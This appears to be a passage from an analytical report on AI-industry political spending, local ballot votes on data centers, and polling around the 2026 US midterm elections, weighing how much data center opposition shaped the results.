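### Motives the groups did not state

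The timing and location of the campaigns suggest motives that their sponsors did not state publicly. Oregon Connects filed its registration on March 4, the same day the Oregon House voted for a bill that included a one-year pause on one of the state's tax breaks for data centers. The group probably registered too late to influence that vote, but in time for the next one. Even with the pause, that tax break alone will save data centers $85 million this year.

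Build American AI started its advertising in three states where the industry also had a lot to lose. OpenAI plans a $15 billion data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and a huge one in central Ohio, where Amazon, Google and Meta also have projects. In Kansas, candidates for governor in both parties' primaries had debated a moratorium while developers were planning many data centers. Moore reports these facts as the industry's stakes in the three states. They are good evidence of an interest, but they don't show how Build American AI chose where to start.

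Republican strategists also wanted the industry to advertise, to help protect a Senate seat in Ohio. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (August 19, 2026) reported on a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. The committee wrote that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, had made data centers his "de facto opponent" in the race against Senator Jon Husted. A Fox News poll had just put Brown 8 points ahead. The committee told AI companies it was up to them to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one," and warned that a Husted defeat would encourage campaigns against data centers in other states.

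Twelve days later, Build American AI announced its campaign, with Ohio among the first three states. The memo may have affected the timing or the choice of Ohio, but it probably didn't cause the campaign, because the group already had the $50 million and a campaign in three states takes longer than 12 days to plan. Build American AI said it was concentrating on issues for the moment rather than particular races, although it announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, on the same day.

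Some people objected to politicians asking companies for this kind of help. One Republican operative complained that the party committee should spend the money it had already raised from technology companies, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Hochul called the committee's request "tone deaf" and said that the Senate had no business telling companies how to market their products.

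The most obvious commercial motive is to avoid losing construction projects, and TechRadar's article on the super PACs points to it. But local bans had delayed few projects, so the companies probably feared other states copying New York more than the bans already in force. The companies did not say this. It is an inference from the spread of restrictions and from Build American AI's attention to the 2027 legislative sessions.

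### How tactics changed by late October

In July, Leading the Future still had $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead. But in congressional races, Sledge found, Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only $8.5 million in the general election by October 26. About $3 million, or 5% of their direct spending, had gone to contested general election races.

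Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of the $8.5 million, mostly to support candidates in safe seats. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before. Leading the Future's network had reported $34 million in cash, so it can't have been short of money.

Leading the Future had entered only one competitive race, in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. By late October, it had spent $2.3 million, about 31% of its general election money, on competitive races. By the end, its affiliates had spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost, and the network's general election total had risen to about $10 million. Nearly all of the late increase therefore seems to have gone to Graham, though the figures come from different trackers and only roughly match. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

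Critics say the networks pulled back because they had misjudged the public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for Public First, said of its rival, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." Public First had an obvious interest in saying so, and it had spent even less on the general election. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

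Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

The Bores primary may have been the turning point. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors AI regulation, as saying that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores similarly said in a statement carried by WYSU (2026) that the donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and failed. But Bores's allies spent more than $15 million on his behalf by most counts, which would raise almost any candidate's standing, so it is impossible to tell from the race how much of his rise came from resentment of the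 attacks.

By the fall, support from an AI super PAC could be a liability. Data for Progress polled over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, sponsored the poll, and the question was a message test, so the result probably overstates how many votes a candidate would lose. Campaigns still took the risk seriously. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) describes a North Carolina advertisement that attacked the Republican House candidate Laurie Buckhout for accepting such support.

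The networks may have reasons besides fear of a backlash to spend in safe seats. In The Intercept's podcast episode *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that they might simply want "a few friends in Congress," since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Fairshake, crypto's main super PAC, has long used the same method. White found that it backed clear or likely favorites in 74 races in 2026 and that all of them won, which earned it goodwill and an impressive record at little risk. In many districts the primary also decides who goes to Congress, so an interest group that wants influence has good reason to spend most of its money early.

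But Fairshake also spent heavily where the outcome was uncertain. Crypto's spending included $58.6 million on three contested general election races that Fairshake's candidates lost. Fairshake had far more money than Leading the Future and no data centers to defend. Still, a preference for safe seats alone doesn't easily explain why Leading the Future entered one contested race and kept $20 million in the bank. Some combination of public hostility and the expensive failure in New York most plausibly explains the rest.

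All of this concerns advertising for and against candidates. Sledge's analysis used Federal Election Commission records, which do not cover most of what Build American AI or the Data Center Coalition's state groups spent. The industry may have reduced its total advertising in October, or it may have moved money from candidate advertising to issue advertising, where viewers are less likely to learn who paid.

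## Candidates' advertising, local ballot votes and polls after the campaign

Candidates in both parties advertised against data centers, while the industry advertised in favor of them. The Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, counted 717 campaigns that had run digital advertisements mentioning data centers by late September, in races from the Senate to county commissions (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). Of the 685 that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and 10 defended them.

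### What candidates advertised

Republicans probably ran 37% of the campaigns that advertised against data centers, while a Republican president was defending them. Greenwood writes that most of the 717 campaigns were Democratic, but the article's party figures (342 Democrats, 236 Republicans and 58 others) add up to 636, so they probably cover only the campaigns that criticized data centers. One of the Republican critics, Perry Johnson, called for a moratorium in Michigan and lost the primary for governor.

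The count measures how many candidates used the issue, but not how many voters saw the advertisements. A council candidate who spent $200 on Facebook counts the same as Sherrod Brown, whose Senate campaign in Ohio spent $437,238. Most campaigns spent less than $500, and the top five accounted for 43% of the estimated $3.26 million total. Critics of data centers spent more than 99% of that money.

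Absecon covered only Meta's platforms and YouTube. On broadcast stations, AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) found 42 advertisements about data centers from January through June and 55 in July and August alone. Broadcasters aired these advertisements more than 15,000 times for $7.6 million, which may include some of the industry's own spending.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, gave a much larger figure. It found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races (100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor) between July 1 and October 30, and put spending on them at about $60 million "by some estimates." Democrats used the messages in 125 of the races and Republicans in 28, so candidates or groups on both sides used them in at least 17.

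The $60 million covers more than data center advertising. Tech Oversight's search terms included "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center," so an advertisement about children's use of social media would count. The group also warns that it could not monitor every station or streaming service, so it probably missed some races.

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, and that so many would not have run ads against data centers unless the message worked. Their choice is some evidence that it did, but campaigns also copy one another, and message tests like the Rainey Center's tend to exaggerate how much a message persuades voters. Shortly before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all*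 (2026).

### Industry money as a line of attack

Some candidates attacked their opponents for taking the industry's money or doing it favors. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico ran advertising about the donations Ken Paxton had received from technology companies. An advertisement in Arizona linked Representative Eli Crane to Jeff Bezos and "data center handouts," and one in Nevada linked Governor Joe Lombardo to Trump's billionaire donors.

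The clearest case was South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than in any other competitive general election race. Stan reports that the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won, even though the network's affiliates had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Andrews was able to campaign against the industry's support for Graham, but nobody has measured whether the nickname won any votes.

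In Nebraska, a similar advertisement criticized Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta, but he beat the independent Dan Osborn. The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, according to White.

### The ballot questions of November 3

Dozens of communities voted directly on data centers, and nearly all chose to restrict or reject them. Jason Miklian, a professor at the University of Oslo, identified 42 ballot questions in 39 jurisdictions across eight states for *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. The restrictive side won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

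Of the 42 questions, 32 were binding and 10 were advisory. Voters approved all 26 binding proposals for bans, moratoriums or conditions on developers, and rejected all six that would have allowed a project or approved an arrangement with a developer. They also approved all three advisory questions in favor of restrictions and rejected all seven in favor of development.

Miklian matched 38 of the jurisdictions to the 2024 presidential vote and found that 29 had voted for Trump and nine for Harris. The restrictive side won 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77.0% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Harris had won 64.7%.

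Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41 ballot measures, of which 40 went against data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in 10 states and found the same exception.

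The totals differ because the counts used different rules for what to include. Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers, and Harwood's rule did not mention data centers. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes voter-approval requirements that residents wrote to stop a data center. Lundry counted seven moratoriums in Maine and Ballotpedia counted three, which would account for four of the six measures between their totals. "All 42" and "40 of 41" are therefore both accurate, but they refer to slightly different lists.

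Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Support varied with the kind of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
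| Bans above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions on a hyperscale data center | 1 | 87% |

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but are less certain when the question is about procedure. But the procedural measures also applied to more than data centers. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, which passed with 55%, required a public vote on any development of more than 50 acres, with or without a data center. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 53% voted to adopt zoning, which would also affect other landowners. Some people who voted no may have wanted to keep data centers out but disliked these other effects.

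A Stockton University poll better supports the idea that distance matters, because it asked the same New Jersey voters about three locations. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

### Why the ballot results are not a national poll

Data centers mostly reach the ballot where people have already organized against one, since residents who welcome a project have no reason to force a vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings to a vote. About 80% voted to overturn them, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

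A rough calculation suggests how much this selection might matter. In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, Lundry reports. If Trenton's Trump and Harris voters had felt the same way as Republicans and Democrats nationally, the restrictive side would have received about

0.77 × 62% + 0.23 × 87% ≈ 68%

The actual result was 12 points higher. In Granville, the same calculation gives 78%, 4 points below the actual result. Local campaigns could have produced these differences by persuading people, or the towns could have been unusually hostile to data centers from the start. Two towns also can't represent 39, and voting for a ban is different from expressing opposition in a poll.

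Even so, selection probably changed the margins more often than the outcomes. By the calculation, the restrictive side would have won comfortably in both towns even without any special local hostility. Some of the electorates were also fairly large. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters chose restriction. In Alhambra, California, a city of about 80,000 people, a partial count showed 83% voting to lock in a ban.

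The side favoring limits also won all six votes that Ballotpedia counted before November 3. In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were to vote on further ballot questions in December.

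It is less clear how much construction such restrictions prevent. Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 others. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of the first group and 47% of the second, but most of the 110 were new projects that had had little time to start. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the share started was 7.9 points lower in the first group, with a 95% range from 16.8 points lower to 2.0 points higher. The restrictions may therefore have had no effect on construction so far.

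### Comments at local meetings

People who speak at public meetings are even more negative than voters. *New report claims 'America hates data centers'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments on data centers were negative.

The selection problem is worse for this figure than for the ballot questions. A neighbor who expects noise has much more reason to spend an evening at a council meeting than someone who is mildly in favor of a data center. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend hearings have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions. A count of comments also gives more weight to people who speak more than once.

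The comments are useful for understanding local politics because council members hear them before voting, but they are not a poll of residents. Nine in ten comments opposed the project, while about three-quarters of voters in the November exit polls opposed a data center in their community. The summer surveys generally found less opposition than the exit polls.

### Opinion before and after the advertising

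Rasmussen Reports is the only pollster here that asked about a local data center both before the industry's fall campaign and after the election. In its June 21–23 survey, 52% of likely voters opposed one and 39% supported one. On November 15–17, 57% were opposed and 35% were in support, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. The firm calls the earlier poll its July survey because it published the results on July 2.

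Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points. The 5-point rise in opposition only slightly exceeds this margin, and the rise in strong opposition from 35% to 38% could easily be chance. The comparison also assumes that Rasmussen introduced the question the same way both times. In June it told people that data centers were "needed to meet the demand" for AI. If the later poll dropped that sentence, the change in wording alone could have raised opposition.

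CNBC's October poll found that 63% of respondents opposed an AI data center within ten miles of their home and 13% supported one. This was one poll, but its figures are very close to those of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey. In both, about a quarter of respondents took neither side.

| Earlier result | Later result | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, June: 52% opposed, 39% in support | Rasmussen Reports, November: 57% opposed, 35% in support | Possibly the introduction |
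| Annenberg, June–July: 61% opposed, 14% in support | CNBC, October: 63% opposed, 13% in support | Pollster, wording and distance |
| NBC News, released September 6: 69% opposed | NBC News exit poll, November: 76% opposed | Method, and from all adults to voters |

CNBC's poll shows why the industry could not rely on people who liked AI to support data centers near them. Political Wire quotes CNBC as saying that 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Only 29% of them supported a data center within ten miles, and 40% opposed one. Support was 24% among all Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 4% among Democrats, 80% of whom were opposed.

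None of these comparisons shows opposition falling after the industry began advertising. The advertisements may still have worked, for example by limiting what would have been a 10-point rise in opposition to 5 points, but nobody knows what opinion would have been without them.

The polls also can't isolate the effect of the industry's advertisements. Between June and November, New York and Texas paused projects, Trump scolded communities that refused data centers, and hundreds of candidates attacked data centers. Some of the change came before the fall campaign started. Opposition in Economist/YouGov polls rose from 60% in late spring to nearly two-thirds by August 31, the day Build American AI announced its plans. Rasmussen found about the same increase over a longer period.

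National polls are poorly suited to detecting the effects of a regional campaign. Build American AI began its campaign in three states, and most respondents elsewhere may never have seen its advertisements. If a campaign reached a fifth of the country and changed the minds of 5% of those people, national opinion would move by 1 point, which is too little for any of these polls to detect.

A better test would poll similar areas with and without the advertisements, before and after they ran. The areas receiving them would have to be chosen at random, because advertisers tend to spend where they expect opposition. Ohio shows the difficulty, because Build American AI and one of the largest campaigns against data centers, Brown's, both began there. Ohio voters later chose the restrictive side in all 21 local measures counted by Lundry and by Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures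 fared across 10 states*. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans had favored a temporary ban on new data centers. If the industry's campaign had any effect in the state, it was too small to win any of those votes.

The evidence makes it unlikely that advertising greatly increased support for data centers. In the Rainey Center's May poll, single statements shifted net opinion by around 30 points toward support. If advertising had moved opinion nearly that much nationwide, support could hardly have stayed near 13% in CNBC's poll or fallen in Rasmussen's.

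### How much the issue mattered to voters

Exit polls are surveys of people who have just voted, usually conducted as they leave polling places, with separate interviews for those who voted early or by mail. The NBC News exit poll found that 76% opposed a data center in their community, and CBS News reported the same figure. The two networks have traditionally shared an exit poll, so the results may not be independent. The separate AP Voter Poll found that about three-quarters were opposed.

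Voters gave very different answers on whether data centers had influenced them, depending on the question:

- In NBC's exit poll, 23% said AI and data centers had been crucial to their choice for Congress and another 33% said they had been a major factor, a total of 56%.
- About one in four called AI data centers crucial in the AP Voter Poll.
- In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.
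- In an October 29 survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot, 3% named data centers the most important issue in their vote, which put the issue 14th of 15.

Data centers were a major factor for 56% of respondents but were not near the top of the list of issues. Respondents could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked, and 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Reason's subheading nevertheless said that a majority had called data centers "a top issue."

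TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and followed up only with those who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. With about 976 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points before weighting, so the 24-point gap is due to the wording.

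OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but the survey's finding that few voters put data centers first matches NBC's, and random assignment makes the wording experiment persuasive whoever paid for it. The lower figure may be too low, because some people might answer no to a screening question too quickly. Neither version measures how many people would have voted differently if data centers had not been an issue.

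In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each. Lundry argues that the election was about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. Reason suggests that anger about data centers added to a broader anger about prices. If they are right, many voters saw data centers as part of the cost-of-living problem, so there may be no clear way to say which of the two a vote was about.

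### Did data centers decide any contests?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and made large gains in the states. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers are especially active. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts suggested in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related.

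In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a local data center, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The survey shows that opposition was widespread but does not link it to how people voted.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers to begin with, so this pattern could appear even if the issue changed no votes. In the exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed data centers. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans opposed them at those rates and all voted for their own party, 58% of the opponents would have voted Democratic.

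The Democratic victory also had many other causes. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, although he thinks the data center fights were an early sign of the scale of the result. Democrats also won both legislative chambers in New Hampshire, which has few data centers. A national swing of this size would have carried many candidates who happened to oppose data centers.

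The individual races are just as hard to interpret:

- Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about 5 points after calling him "the face of data centers." A Fox News poll had put Brown 8 points ahead in August. A single poll's lead is imprecise, but there is no sign that months of attacks on data centers increased it.
- Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promising to halt new data center approvals. Abbott had already halted grid approvals himself, so voters were not choosing between a supporter of unlimited construction and an opponent.
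- Democrats unexpectedly won New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, which Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, presents as a sign of the part data centers played. In a close race, any issue that moves one voter in a hundred can be decisive, but so can many others.

Results from races with heavy technology spending are also inconclusive. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Most of the super PACs' money came from crypto. The crypto industry's main super PAC supported Republicans in all four of its competitive general election races and lost three, as one would expect in a bad year for Republicans.

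Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry's dispute lost, including those supported by Public First, the network that wants stricter AI rules. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than those backed by its rival, Leading the Future. Candidates' party seems to have mattered more than which network backed them.

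An analysis by the group Humans First found that Republican counties with data center projects moved away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Since the whole country moved that way, the result would suggest that data centers played a role only if those counties moved further than similar Republican counties without projects.

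Reason cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats whose ads did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did less to distinguish Democrats from them. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new message, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised.

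After the election, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a poll for Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power wants politicians to campaign on the issue, and voters who have just chosen Democrats are likely to prefer them on most subjects. The figure is better evidence of the parties' reputations in November than of what decided the election.
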